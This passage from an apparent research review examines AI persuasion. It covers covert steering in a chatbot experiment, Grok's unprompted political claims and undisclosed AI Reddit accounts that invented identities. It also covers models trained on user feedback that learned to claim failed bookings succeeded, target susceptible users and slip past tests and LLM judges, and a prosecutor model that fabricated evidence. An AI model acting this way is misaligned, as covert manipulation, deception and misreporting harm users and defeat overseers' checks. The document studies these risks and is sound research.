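o3 did no better than chance when it had to discover the program's views. It asked an average of 4.7 questions and revealed 5.3 facts per game, while human persuaders asked 6.1 and revealed 2.5. With real people as targets, o3 did at least as well as human persuaders, but its lead was statistically significant only when it could see the target's views. It asked less than one question per game when those views were hidden.

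The information that o3 gave people in the role-playing games with hidden views would have persuaded the rational program only 2% of the time. Even so, people almost never made a worse choice than the program would have made with the same information. When two proposals seemed equally good, the program kept its first choice, while people may have gone along with the persuader. People also volunteered what they wanted to know, and those with their own views could change their minds about what mattered.

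The program may have been an unfairly difficult partner for a model that learned from ordinary, cooperative conversation, and models released since o3 may plan better. The results still show that a persuasive message is weak evidence that its writer worked out what the reader was thinking, since general arguments and plenty of facts may be enough to persuade.

The clinic's model, however, has a file, so its situation is closer to the games in which persuaders could see their targets' views. In those games, o3 beat human persuaders with every kind of target. Seeing people's real views also raised its success rate from 43% to 94%, which would be a far larger benefit than any other experiment has found. But those rates come from only 23 and 18 games respectively, and the difference was no longer significant when the researchers relaxed their rules for excluding games.

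A model can plausibly match a sentence to a fear it has read about, but nobody has shown that this reliably works better than a good sentence written for everyone. A clinic could test this by swapping letters between patients. If a letter written for a frightened patient raises bookings just as much among patients who are not afraid, the patient's file added nothing to the letter's effect, even if the model used the file to choose it. The nurse reviewing the letter would then be at less of a disadvantage, because a trial on ordinary patients would show most of its effect.

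## Evidence from ordinary use and from deployed systems

In most of the trials so far, the researchers arranged the persuasive conversations. Participants debated a policy or picked a book because someone paid them to. An operator who wants to steer people through an everyday chatbot has to wait until the subject comes up. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested how much difference this makes. They built a chatbot similar to ChatGPT and had 3,160 American voters use it for about three months.

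### Eight weeks with a hidden aim

Participants spent the first four weeks getting used to the chatbot, earning small payments for tasks such as planning a trip. The researchers then randomly divided them into three groups. For 1,422 people, the model had a hidden instruction to argue against their view of universal basic income (UBI), a regular payment from the government to everyone. Another 1,106 people used the chatbot without that instruction. The remaining 632 did the same, but during the final survey they also had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view of UBI.

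The hidden instruction allowed the model to raise UBI at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only if the conversation had already touched on something like jobs, taxes or automation. The team chose the wording by replaying participants' earlier messages under different instructions and looking for one that made the model bring up UBI often but naturally. During the experiment, a second model reviewed the replies to keep the persuasion inconspicuous. If it judged a mention in the closing paragraph of a reply to be forced, the software deleted that paragraph before the participant saw it.

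| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One overt conversation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Change in opinion, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Plausible range | 0.00 to 0.07 | 0.31 to 0.41 |
| Change in support for a UBI of $1,500 a month, in percentage points | 1 | 21 |
| Increase in feeling that the chatbot was trying to persuade, in standard deviations | 0.13 | 1.55 |
| Increase in feeling that it was biased, in standard deviations | 0.12 | 1.28 |
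| Typical number of words in sentences naming UBI, per conversation | 54 | 212 |

A change of 0.034 standard deviations would move someone from the median to about the 51st percentile, while 0.36 would move them to the 64th. The covert effect was statistically significant on the researchers' planned one-sided test, but its plausible range just reaches zero. Weekly surveys during the eight weeks showed no clear effect and no sign of one building up.

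The failure was not due to the models or the issue. In a separate test with 1,000 people, one conversation with either of the chatbot's two underlying models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, moved opinions on universal basic income by more than half a standard deviation. The researchers had picked this issue because few people hold firm views on it and it fits into many everyday conversations about money and work.

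### How few people met the argument

Velez and colleagues expected nearly everyone in the covert group to see UBI mentioned at least once. After five weeks, only a third had. The researchers then gave all three groups an economics story in the chatbot's daily news digest and suggested questions about money on its home page. By the end, 60% of the covert group had seen UBI mentioned, and the chatbot had raised it in about 3.4% of their conversations.

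The chatbot sometimes mentioned UBI without arguing its assigned side. When it was supposed to oppose UBI, it often described the benefits first and then expressed some doubt. On a stricter count, 44% of the covert group had at least one conversation in which the chatbot argued its assigned side, and the group averaged 1.2 of these per person over the eight weeks.

The figure of 0.034 therefore averages over many people who never met the argument. Among those who answered the final survey, the hidden instruction raised the share who met it by 51 percentage points. If the instruction had no effect on anyone else, then

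effect on people who met the argument = 0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07

The published estimate is 0.068, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.136. It would be too high if hedged mentions, which do not count as exposure, also influenced some people. Even so, it is only about a fifth of the effect of the overt conversation.

The researchers also tested whether more exposure had more effect. They used each person's conversations from the first four weeks to predict how often UBI would come up later. The third of participants with the highest predictions went on to average 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for the third with the lowest, but they were no more persuaded. This is weak evidence that extra exposure had no effect. If every conversation had added the same small amount, the two groups would have differed by only about 0.03 standard deviations, and the estimate is too imprecise to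 rule that out.

How recently the opening occurred may matter as well. Among people who had an opening for UBI in the day before the final survey, the estimated effect of meeting the argument was 0.14 standard deviations, compared with 0.087 when the window was a week. The researchers ran this analysis after seeing the results, and people sorted themselves into these groups by how they used the chatbot. Taken at face value, the estimates roughly break down the tenfold gap between covert and overt persuasion. Counting only people who met the argument doubles the covert effect, and counting only recent openings doubles it again. The remaining factor of about 2.6 would come from the difference between a passing remark and a whole conversation on the subject.

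### What users and a reward model made of it

People in the covert group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them, by 0.12 to 0.13 points on a five-point scale. They were also a little less willing to recommend it or keep using it. These differences were barely significant after correcting for the number of questions, and the researchers had added the questions to their plan late. The group sent about as many messages as the others and trusted the chatbot as much.

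The covert approach had about 9% of the overt conversation's effect on opinion, about 8% of its effect on the sense of being persuaded, and about 9% of its effect on perceived bias. The comparison is loose because one set of ratings covers an app that people had used for weeks and the other covers a single chat. But in the book-shopping experiment, concealment also reduced influence and detection by about the same proportion. The model did not find wording in either case that hid its influence without weakening it.

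The researchers also ran a test resembling a review, using 437 messages to which the chatbot had replied by naming UBI. They generated a second reply to each message under the overt instruction and scored both replies with a publicly available reward model. The covert replies scored 0.41 standard deviations higher. When the overt reply also raised UBI, the covert one scored higher 80% of the time. Training on such scores would therefore favour covert arguments over overt ones. The researchers did not score the covert replies against ordinary replies with no hidden aim, so it is unknown whether including the argument lowered the scores.

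### The conclusion, and a pilot that qualifies it

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger chatbots pose to democracy, because they measure the effect of a persuasive conversation once it has started, and such conversations seldom start on their own. A company that wanted a large effect would have to make its chatbot raise politics more often or argue harder, which users or outside auditors would be more likely to notice.

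They also list reasons why a determined company might do better. They tested only one issue, used a deliberately restrained instruction, and did not train the model to persuade. A company could use slanted sources, or push users to the left or right on many subjects at once. Participants had used the chatbot for only a month and had agreed to a study that might expose them to persuasive information. Other features of the study made persuasion easier than in ordinary life. Participants earned $4 for each week they had at least ten conversations, and opinions on UBI should be easier to change than opinions on a familiar controversy.

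An earlier pilot on the same platform suggests another limit. In July 2026, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. For a random half, a hidden instruction told the model to argue that social media is good for mental health, leave out the harms unless the user raised them, and steer web searches towards favourable sources. The other half got a balanced account. Opinions became more favourable by 0.17 standard deviations, five times the covert effect on UBI. The shift fell to 0.10 after three weeks and had nearly vanished after nine. The selective evidence also made people less likely to agree that scientists consider social media harmful.

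The researchers had not registered the pilot in advance, and it differed from the main experiment in other ways besides whether the subject came up. But the aim was hidden in both. The small UBI result is good evidence that a chatbot achieves little by dropping remarks about a policy into conversations about other things. We can infer much less from it about slanted answers to questions that people ask.

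### Why the book shop gave a different result

In the book-shopping experiment, a chatbot with a hidden aim more than doubled the share of people who chose a sponsored book. Several differences could explain why the UBI chatbot had so little effect.

| | Book shop | Covert UBI chatbot | Clinic letter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Does the subject come up? | Always | In 3.4% of conversations | Always |
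| Is a choice pending? | Yes, during the conversation | No | Yes |
| How settled is the preference? | Probably weak | An existing opinion, often a mild one | Possibly strong, if the patient dreads surgery |
| How much text carries the persuasion? | Most of the conversation | A few sentences | One sentence |

A small push is easier to see when someone is about to make a choice. If a shopper would rate two books at 70 and 71 out of 100, a push of 2 points towards the first is enough to change the purchase. Someone who rates a policy at 20 could move by 10 points and still oppose it. An immediate choice also leaves no time for the effect to fade, whereas weeks could pass between a remark about UBI and the final survey.

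The shopping chatbot also supplied most of what people knew about the alternatives, and it could make a rival book sound dull. Participants in the UBI experiment already had an opinion, which the model was told to argue against, and they could read about the economy elsewhere.

Nobody has varied these four features one at a time, so their relative importance is uncertain. The clinic letter shares the first two with the book shop, so the UBI result is a poor reason to dismiss the letter. But the letter relies on a single sentence, and a patient is likely to care more about an operation than a shopper does about a novel.

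Political subjects offer few opportunities of this kind. Velez and colleagues cite an analysis by Anthropic, Claude's developer, which found that about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026 concerned elections or voting. Only about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. Buying decisions are a more obvious opportunity, and companies already pay to reach people who are making them.

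### Advertising next to the answer

In February 2026, OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT to adults in the United States who use its free plan or its cheapest paid plan. By October, ads had reached 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. Under the rules described in OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), each ad is labeled "sponsored", appears separately from the answer and does not influence it. During the test, the company kept ads away from conversations about health, mental health and politics.

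EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes how ChatGPT selects and displays advertisements. One system converts the conversation into search queries and numerical summaries and uses them to look for matching advertisements. A language model also proposes candidates. Filters then check relevance, targeting and policy, and an auction sets the placement and the price. The winning advertisement appears below the reply, with a neutral introduction written by a different model. All these steps use models and code separate from the system that writes the answer.

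If the separation works as described, an advertiser's payment cannot affect the wording of the answer. The book shop had no such separation, because the same model advised the shopper and promoted the books. OpenAI may have considered something closer to the book shop's arrangement. AdGuard's *ChatGPT is rolling out ads* relays a December 2025 report by The Information, a technology news site, that the company had discussed including sponsored content in replies, for example by featuring the beauty chain Sephora when someone asks about mascara.

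Users can see an advertisement's label and position, but they depend on OpenAI to tell them whether the answer above it is independent. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that advertising had not affected its measures of consumer trust. This is only weak evidence that answers are not steered, because trust did not fall in the UBI experiment either, even though participants sensed some bias.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of "Sponsored Agents", a newer format that again allows persuasion through conversation. A person who clicks on an advertisement can talk to an AI agent sponsored by the business. The Korean journalist 최 (2026), in *챗GPT 광고, 배너 넘어 '대화형'으로⋯오픈AI, 후원 에이전트 시험*, reports that these conversations are clearly labelled as advertising and kept separate from ChatGPT's own answers and the user's earlier chats. The person has chosen to talk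 to a seller, but labels did not significantly reduce sponsored choices in the book shop, so they may not offer much protection once the conversation begins. OpenAI is also introducing a feature that adapts advertising copy to the conversation, so someone who checks an advertiser's original text may not see what each reader sees.

### Grok and South Africa

Some steering in deployed systems has been obvious. Velez and colleagues recount that in May 2025, Elon Musk's chatbot, Grok, started bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about unrelated topics such as baseball or sinus treatments. By 17 May, The New York Times had published a column about it by the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci, under a headline that referred to a single "hilarious, terrifying day".

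Grok's users could tell from their own conversations that something was wrong, because the claims had nothing to do with their questions. The UBI instruction avoided this problem by telling the model to bring up the subject only when it was relevant, but as a result it reached few people. The Grok episode shows that a widely used chatbot can start pushing a political claim without any user asking for it, but not whether anyone came to believe the claim.

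### Undisclosed accounts on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran more than 30 AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Users argued with the accounts, apparently without noticing they were AI. Posters who change their mind, even partly, award a "delta" to the comment that persuaded them.

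*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers' own summary, describes how they produced the comments. Language models wrote 16 replies to each post, and an LLM judge chose one through a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the chosen reply for harmful or unethical content, and the software posted it after a delay. This process was close to the selection model with k = 16, though nobody measured how well the judge's choices matched real effects. Some replies also drew on the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had inferred from up to 100 of the poster's earlier posts and comments.

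Personalised AI comments earned a delta 18% of the time, generic ones 17%, and those from a model trained on past winners 9%. Human comments earned one 3% of the time, which suggests that the AI accounts were three to six times as persuasive as human commenters.

That comparison is weak. The researchers assigned posts at random to the three AI versions, but not to AI or human commenters. The human figure includes everyone who replied, even carelessly. The researchers also dropped 583 of the 1,061 posts because someone later deleted them, and the remaining posts may have been unusual. A delta is a public gesture by someone who has asked for counterarguments, and nobody measured opinions before and after. The randomized comparison between the AI versions is more trustworthy, and again suggests that personal information adds little.

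The accounts also hid a different fact than the UBI chatbot did. Everyone on the forum knows that commenters want to change the poster's mind, but these users did not know that the commenter was a machine.

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment on 17 March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators told users on 26 April. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The moderators released the comments with Reddit's permission, and Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analysed them in *How Far Did They Go?* with the help of a language model.

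Of the 1,532 AI comments, 43% claimed an identity in the first person, such as a profession or an experience of trauma. About 65% appealed to personal experience, and 75% cited outside sources such as studies or laws. In earlier research on human counterarguments from the same forum, most comments made no claim to authority. The AI comments also disagreed with the poster more often, in 93% of cases, which is less surprising because the forum requires direct replies to challenge the post.

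Jaidka and Ahmed also looked for reasoning that invites known mental shortcuts. The most common kind, found in 44% of comments, used a vivid case to suggest that something happens often. Their abstract lists confirmation bias first among the especially common triggers, but they found it in 24% of comments, which ranks it fifth of the eight they studied. The human figures come from other threads. The analysis does not link any tactic to the award of a delta, so it describes how the models wrote but does not show which tactics worked.

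The invented identities reverse the usual positions of reader and reviewer. Readers could not tell that "I work in tech" was false. The researcher who reviewed the comments knew that a machine had written them and could have rejected every such claim, but approved them anyway. Even a reviewer with all the necessary information will stop such a message only if they treat the problem as a reason to reject it.

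### Steering that nobody noticed

Grok's claims came to light because they were blatant, and the Reddit accounts because the people running them confessed. Neither route would reveal a competent operator who kept quiet. The number of known cases depends on two unknowns:

expected known cases = number of cases × chance that each one comes to light

One known case is consistent with either a single operator who was certain to be caught or 50 operators who each had a 2% chance of exposure. The known cases are a biased sample because clumsy steering is more likely to become news than subtle steering. But the lack of known subtle cases is not evidence that they are common.

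In the UBI experiment, a chatbot's hidden aim raised users' average rating of how much it seemed to be trying to persuade them by only 0.13 points. One user's rating could not reveal a difference that small. The researchers could detect it because they had about 2,000 ratings and a randomly assigned group whose chatbot had no hidden aim. Ordinary users have no comparison group, although outsiders can compare the answers a chatbot gives to the same questions.

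The experiment also gives a rough upper bound on what an unnoticed campaign of the same kind is likely to achieve. Passing remarks about one policy raised support for it by an estimated 1 percentage point, with a plausible range from a fall of 1.6 points to a rise of 3.7. An effect of that size could still decide a close vote. No comparable field experiment covers shopping advice or medical letters, where the subject always comes up and the reader is about to choose. If a clinic's letters led to a few extra bookings, there would probably be no incident to report, because each patient would simply have made a decision.

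## What models learn when they are trained on readers' reactions

In most of the experiments so far, someone told the model what to promote. A model might also learn to steer its readers without being told to, because its training rewarded it for how they reacted. The invented clinic that trains its model on bookings is an example. Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained real models in a similar way, using simulated users, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024).

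### Training on simulated approval

The researchers began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model whose safety training made it behave well in nearly all of their test situations. A second language model played the users who talked to it and rated its answers from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the highest-rated sixteenth of the conversations as if users had given them a thumbs-up, and the lowest-rated sixteenth as if users had given them a thumbs-down. They trained the model to write more like the first group and less like the second, then repeated the process with the updated model.

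| Setting | Situation | What the model learned to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Therapy | The user wants encouragement to continue a harmful habit | Encourage the habit and leave out its harms |
| Booking | The booking tool fails, and the user cannot see the error | Claim that the booking succeeded, or put the user off the trip |
| Advice | The user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as gambling | Leave out the drawbacks, so that more users try it |
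| Politics | The question reveals the user's opinion | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training. They also appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters.

Some settings rewarded manipulation more than usual. The booking tool kept failing, and in the advice setting, users who took the harmful step had a good experience and gave higher ratings afterwards. The experiment therefore shows that this kind of training can produce manipulation, but not how often it would in practice.

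Much of the learned behaviour was also blatant. The therapy model told a pharmacist with a lottery addiction that taking medication from work and selling it was a clever plan. Any reviewer would reject that reply. The booking and advice models wrote messages more like the clinic letter. The question "are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?" can sound considerate after a failed booking, and an answer that leaves out the drawbacks of gambling may contain no false sentence.

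### Singling out 2% of users

In a second version of the therapy setting, only some users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model had notes describing these users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else proper advice.

A short calculation shows why their small number was no protection. Suppose that harmful encouragement raises a susceptible user's rating by g points and lowers anyone else's by l points, and that p is the chance that the current user is susceptible. Encouragement then pays on average if

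p × g > (1 − p) × l

Without any information about the user, the probability p that they are susceptible is 2%, so encouragement increases expected reward only if the gain g from encouraging a susceptible user is more than 49 times the loss l from encouraging anyone else. A note that reliably identifies susceptible users raises p to nearly 100% for them, so encouraging them increases expected reward however rare they are. Their rarity should mainly slow learning, because the model is trained on fewer examples of them.

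The cue doesn't have to be related to vulnerability. In one variant, half of the users were susceptible and the notes distinguished them only by their favourite colour. The model learned to encourage harmful habits in users who liked red, and it learned this faster than when the notes described users as gullible. Williams and colleagues suggest that the word "gullible" may at first make a model more careful. When nothing in the opening message distinguished the users, the model had to judge them from the conversation and made more mistakes. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of conversations with other users.

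A clinic's model could similarly learn to use a patient's postcode to decide when to give the survival figure, if postcodes predicted who responds to it. A nurse who checked whether the letter exploited the patient's fear would miss this. Checking a sample of letters might miss it too. If the model treats 2% of patients differently, a reviewer who reads 50 letters at random has a 36% chance of seeing none that were sent to those patients.

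### What the tests and filters missed

Williams and colleagues gave the trained models published tests for toxicity and for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The scores often hardly changed. When only 2% of users in training were susceptible, the therapy model scored about the same as the original. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data improved test scores but did little to stop the harmful behaviour, even when they made up as much as 75% of the data.

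The researchers also had an LLM judge remove harmful conversations before each round of training, which often reduced the harm. In the booking setting, however, the model stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and instead learned to discourage users from booking. The judge often failed to remove these conversations, even though it could see the error and the researchers had told it that hiding errors from the user was deceptive.

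This resembles the selection model because the filter blocked one way of winning approval, so training favoured another that the filter was worse at recognising. The judge had the same information as the trained model here, so a lack of information doesn't explain its failure to recognise the behaviour.

In other cases, a judge lacked information about the user. When the researchers measured harm in milder situations, such as encouragement to overspend, their judge counted a reply as harmful only when given the note saying that the user was gullible. The same words can be acceptable for one reader and harmful for another.

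Asking the model for its reasons did not reliably expose the problem. When the researchers told a therapy model to write out its reasoning before replying, the reasoning almost always presented harmful encouragement as good for the user. This reasoning may not reflect how the model produced its answer, so it doesn't establish the model's aim. But a reviewer who accepted the explanation would have approved the advice that training had rewarded.

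### Rewarding a change of belief

While the simulated users in those experiments rewarded answers they liked, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) rewarded persuasion in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*. They built a courtroom game from 1,221 criminal trials held at the Old Bailey in London between 1674 and 1913. A model played the prosecutor and received the recorded evidence, while a larger model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, played a juror. After each of three arguments, the juror stated how likely it was to convict. The prosecutor's reward was the total change in that probability, plus a small bonus for correct formatting.

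With a stubborn juror, who began at 10%, training raised the average change to 0.86 for both main models, from 0.49 for Qwen3-4B and 0.37 for the larger Qwen3-8B. The largest possible gain from that starting point was 0.90, so the trained prosecutors came close to certain conviction.

They did this partly by inventing claims. The average rose from about one per game to more than six. In a case about a bag of clothes stolen from a sailor, the trained model cited a handwritten confession and a surveillance video from a pub, neither of which was in the evidence. The model distorted real evidence more often and pressed the juror to adopt a particular probability. Invented claims also became more common in two games the model had not trained on, one about selling a house and the other about nutrition.

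The juror was unusually easy to fool because its instructions said that the prosecutor might withhold evidence but that whatever he revealed was always true. Kamenica and Gentzkow assumed this rule for their prosecutor, but nothing in the game enforced it. A real juror would have objected to mention of a surveillance video in a trial from before 1913, and a real patient might doubt some of a clinic's claims. The gains therefore probably overstate how well inventing facts would work on people who know that a writer can lie.

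A reviewer with the evidence file could also have caught these inventions by comparing each claim with the file, as the researchers' LLM judge did. The experiment shows that rewarding a model for changing readers' beliefs can teach it to mislead without anyone asking it to, but most of its evidence is about falsehoods that a well-informed reviewer can find.

The trained model may not have been able to warn a reviewer about the claims it invented. Wei and colleagues asked models whether claims invented by them or their earlier versions were true. Later versions made more mistakes about the same claims, and all versions made more when asked in the middle of the trial. Some inventions may therefore have been errors that the model did not recognise. Training it to detect false claims made it almost perfect at the detection task but barely changed how often it used misleading or coercive tactics.

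### Which safeguards worked

Instructions that listed permitted and forbidden tactics helped before training. Honest examples to imitate also helped, especially for the smaller model when the examples came from GPT-5.4-mini. Both effects faded as training continued to reward only belief change. The model sometimes wrote in its reasoning that a tactic was forbidden just before using it in the argument.

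Changing the reward worked better. The researchers subtracted 0.3 from the score for each forbidden tactic that an LLM judge found, and kept the list of permitted and forbidden tactics in the instructions.

| Model and preparation | Fall in forbidden tactics | Rise in belief change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B, instructions only | 57% | 27% |
| Qwen3-4B, with GPT-5.4-mini's examples | 72% | 31% |
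| Qwen3-8B, instructions only | 55% | 26% |
| Qwen3-8B, with GPT-5.4-mini's examples | 61% | 49% |

Combining instructions, examples and penalties gave the best balance of honesty and persuasiveness, but the models gained less in persuasiveness than when only belief change counted. In that case, the gain was about 76% for Qwen3-4B and 132% for Qwen3-8B. Penalties reduced coercion more than distortion.

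One weakness is that the same model played the juror, set the penalties and counted the forbidden tactics afterwards. A prosecutor could therefore have learned to hide forbidden tactics from that model as well as to use fewer of them. This is less worrying because people who checked the model's verdicts on 30 games, including some played by models trained with penalties, agreed with 95% of the verdicts.

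The list of tactics matters more for the clinic letter. Only 11 of the 42 tactics on it were forbidden. Framing, priming, anchoring, time pressure and appeals to fear or guilt were all allowed. A letter that gave a frightened patient the survival figure because that figure increased bookings would not have been penalised. The published training curves track only the forbidden tactics, so they don't show whether penalties pushed the models towards framing instead.

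### Does training teach selective disclosure?

Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, built a training game on the theory of Bayesian persuasion, in which a persuader, such as a prosecutor, can influence others by choosing which true facts to reveal. They rewarded a small model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, for moving another model's opinion on a seven-point scale. Training raised the average gain over three rounds of argument from 0.21 to 0.38 points. The gain also rose with two kinds of simulated reader that were not used in training, so the model had learned more than how to persuade one particular reader.

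The evidence that the trained model learned to disclose facts selectively is weak. Cheng and You compared messages from several untrained models and found that the larger models' messages became less alike as a discussion went on. They interpret this as adaptive disclosure, which fits the theory, but a model that had more arguments to make would produce the same pattern. Their examples suggest that the trained model included more information and expressed its confidence more carefully, which could make its messages more useful as well as more persuasive.

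### Training on an audience's preferences

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to compete for the approval of simulated customers, voters and social media users. A model wrote two messages about each product, candidate or news story, and 20 simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, chose between them. The researchers then trained the model on the winning message. In one version, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments. The table shows the percentage of messages with each problem before and after training with this version.

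| Problem | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Misrepresentation in sales | 0.9 → 1.3 | 2.3 → 2.6 |
| Populism in elections | 26.7 → 29.9 | 23.0 → 25.0 |
| Disinformation in elections | 5.7 → 7.2 | 5.1 → 6.4 |
| Harmful encouragement on social media | 1.6 → 1.9 | 1.0 → 1.4 |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.7 → 4.8 | 7.8 → 5.5 |

Most of these changes are small. The "188.6% more disinformation" in the abstract is one model's rise from 1.7% to 4.8%, while the other model's disinformation fell. The abstract also reports a 6.3% increase in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from two different training methods. When the researchers described the simulated people by age, income and similar facts instead of biographies, populism and misrepresentation still rose on average, but election disinformation did not, and harmful encouragement fell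 slightly.

Falsehoods explain little of the sales result. El and Zou showed real people product descriptions written by Llama before and after training and asked which would make them more likely to buy. People chose the trained model's text in 520 of 925 cases, or 56%. An LLM judge found misrepresentations in only 2.6% of the trained model's descriptions. Even if every one of those had won its comparison, they would account for little more than 1 point of the 6-point advantage over an even split.

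Most of the added appeal therefore probably came from wording that a fact-checker would have passed. This is some of the closest evidence that training on reactions can produce persuasive text without obvious falsehoods. But the trained descriptions may just have been clearer or livelier. Participants were also judging which text seemed more persuasive, and O'Keefe's review found that such judgments are a poor guide to which message changes behaviour.

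### When the readers are real

In nearly all of these training experiments, the readers were language models. Simulated readers can respond to the wrong features of a message, and *PRISM-X* (2026) found that they were more sycophantic than real users. A model trained on their reactions may learn tricks that don't work on people, or fail to learn tricks that would.

Training on real reactions has had more modest results. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations with British participants and used it to pick each reply. With freely downloadable models, this increased opinion change by 2.32 points. Training those models to copy the most persuasive earlier conversations increased it by only 0.26 points, which could have been chance.

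The selected replies contained 1.15 more factual claims per conversation, which at about 0.3 points per claim would account for only about 0.35 of the 2.32 points. This estimate is rough because the 0.3 figure comes from comparing different persuasion strategies. Still, the reward model seems to have learned other features of persuasive replies, which a reviewer who only counted and checked claims would miss.

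Meta has trained a chatbot on its users' reactions. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, built a reward model that predicts whether a user will mark a reply with a heart (a "Love" reaction). They combined it with existing rewards for helpfulness and safety and tested the resulting chatbots on real users. The version that gave the most weight to Love reactions received 28% more of them. Users mark only about 0.1% of messages this way, so the increase would be from about 1 heart per 1,000 messages to roughly 1.3.

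The most visible change was a more positive, bubbly tone. Too much training on this reward also produced endings such as "Bye! Sending Love!", because users often leave a heart when they close a conversation. Helpfulness and safety scores also fell. These changes don't resemble hidden steering towards a decision, but the model was rewarded for users' affection, and nobody measured whether the friendlier chatbot changed what users believed or did.

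Advertising offers a more direct incentive. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes AdLlama, which Meta trained with a reward model to write advertisements and then tested in live experiments. Providers may not restrict the subjects where this incentive is strongest. OpenAI's service rejected the election material when El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o-mini on it, but they found no comparable restriction on training for sales or social media engagement.

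### Rewarding the quality of the text alone

If the clinic rewarded only the nurse's rating, training would not push the model to learn which sentence works on frightened patients. Williams and colleagues make a related point about paid annotators. A model usually has no information about the annotator who will rate its answer, so it can learn only what appeals to annotators in general. Annotators who talk to the model themselves are an exception, because they may reveal something about their tastes and weaknesses.

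Rewarding quality alone would therefore remove much of the incentive for targeting, but it would not make the wording neutral. Raters respond to framing too, as did the physicians who preferred surgery when its outcomes were described in terms of survival, so a model trained on the nurse's ratings could learn to send the survival figure to everyone. Training on human ratings can also teach models to convince raters that wrong answers are right, as Wen and others found in work cited by Williams and colleagues.

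None of these experiments trained one copy of a model on text quality and another on readers' reactions, then gave both copies' writing to real readers and independent reviewers. That comparison would show how much hidden influence comes from the part of the reward based on readers' reactions.

Developers may also combine the two, as Meta did. A simple version of such a reward is

reward = quality + w × reader's reaction

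where w is the weight on the reaction. If w is large, the model can gain by giving up visible quality, for example by writing a pushy letter that gets more bookings. If w is small, it gains little from anything the nurse would mark down. But when the nurse rates two letters equally, even a small w favours the one that gets more bookings.

A low weight on readers' reactions therefore discourages steering that reviewers can see but leaves some incentive for steering they can't. Meta's results fit the claim about visible steering. With the weight on Love reactions cut to a third, training still increased them by 9.7%, with only a slight loss of helpfulness.

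## Whether reviewers can detect the intended effect

If training leaves a model with a slant that its reviewers miss, the obvious remedy is a better reviewer. In *Unknown Unknowns*, Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026) tested how well software can detect what they call *hidden intentions*, covert aims in a model's replies that can steer what users believe or do.

### Ten kinds of hidden intention

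Their ten categories are deliberate vagueness, unjustified claims of authority, excessive caution, invented consensus ("most people think..."), unsafe computer code, covert advertising, political slant, reinforcing what users already believe, emotional pressure, and disinformation. To check that these occur in practice, the researchers wrote five prompts for each category and gave them to three publicly available models. Every model produced at least one example. The prompts were meant to provoke the behaviour, so the test shows that it occurs but not how common it is.

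To measure detection, the researchers needed texts in which they had planted the hidden intentions themselves. They had two small models answer 4,000 prompts and used software to make the models express a hidden intention in half of the answers. The models expressed each intention openly and in a single reply, so the test was easier than finding a subtle slant in a long conversation.

Simple classifiers trained on manipulative answers often failed when the same tactic appeared with a new subject. In several categories, their F1 score fell below 0.15 on a scale of 0 to 1. This score combines the share of manipulative answers they caught with the share of flagged answers that were manipulative. The classifiers also flagged harmless answers that shared vocabulary or style with manipulative ones.

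LLM judges did better, especially when given a description of the category to look for. In the table, false alarms are the share of clean answers that a judge flagged, and misses are the share of manipulative answers that it passed.

| Judge | False alarms, with description | Misses, with description | False alarms, without | Misses, without |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 12% | 19% | 20% |
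| GPT-5.4 | 11% | 18% | 10% | 27% |
| Mistral Medium 3 | 8% | 15% | 4% | 40% |
| o3 | 10% | 22% | 3% | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15% | 7% | 66% | 2% |

Without a description, o3 missed more than half of the manipulative answers, while Claude Opus 4 flagged two-thirds of the clean ones. Both models reason before they answer, yet GPT-4.1, which does not, had a lower average error than either. The newer GPT-5.4 had fewer false alarms than GPT-4.1 but more misses, so the average of its two error rates was only slightly lower, at 18.5% compared with 19.5%. The test did not include the strongest models of late 2026, which may do better.

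Srivastav and colleagues could read the reasoning of one judge, Qwen QwQ-32B, and found that it often justified calling a manipulative answer harmless. Some apparent false alarms may have been correct, because an answer could contain a second kind of manipulation that the researchers had not planted. This does not explain the misses, because the researchers had planted the manipulation in those answers.

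Giving the judges all ten descriptions at once helped only partly. GPT-4.1's miss rate fell to 9%, but its false alarm rate rose to 29%, and o3 still missed a third of the manipulative answers.

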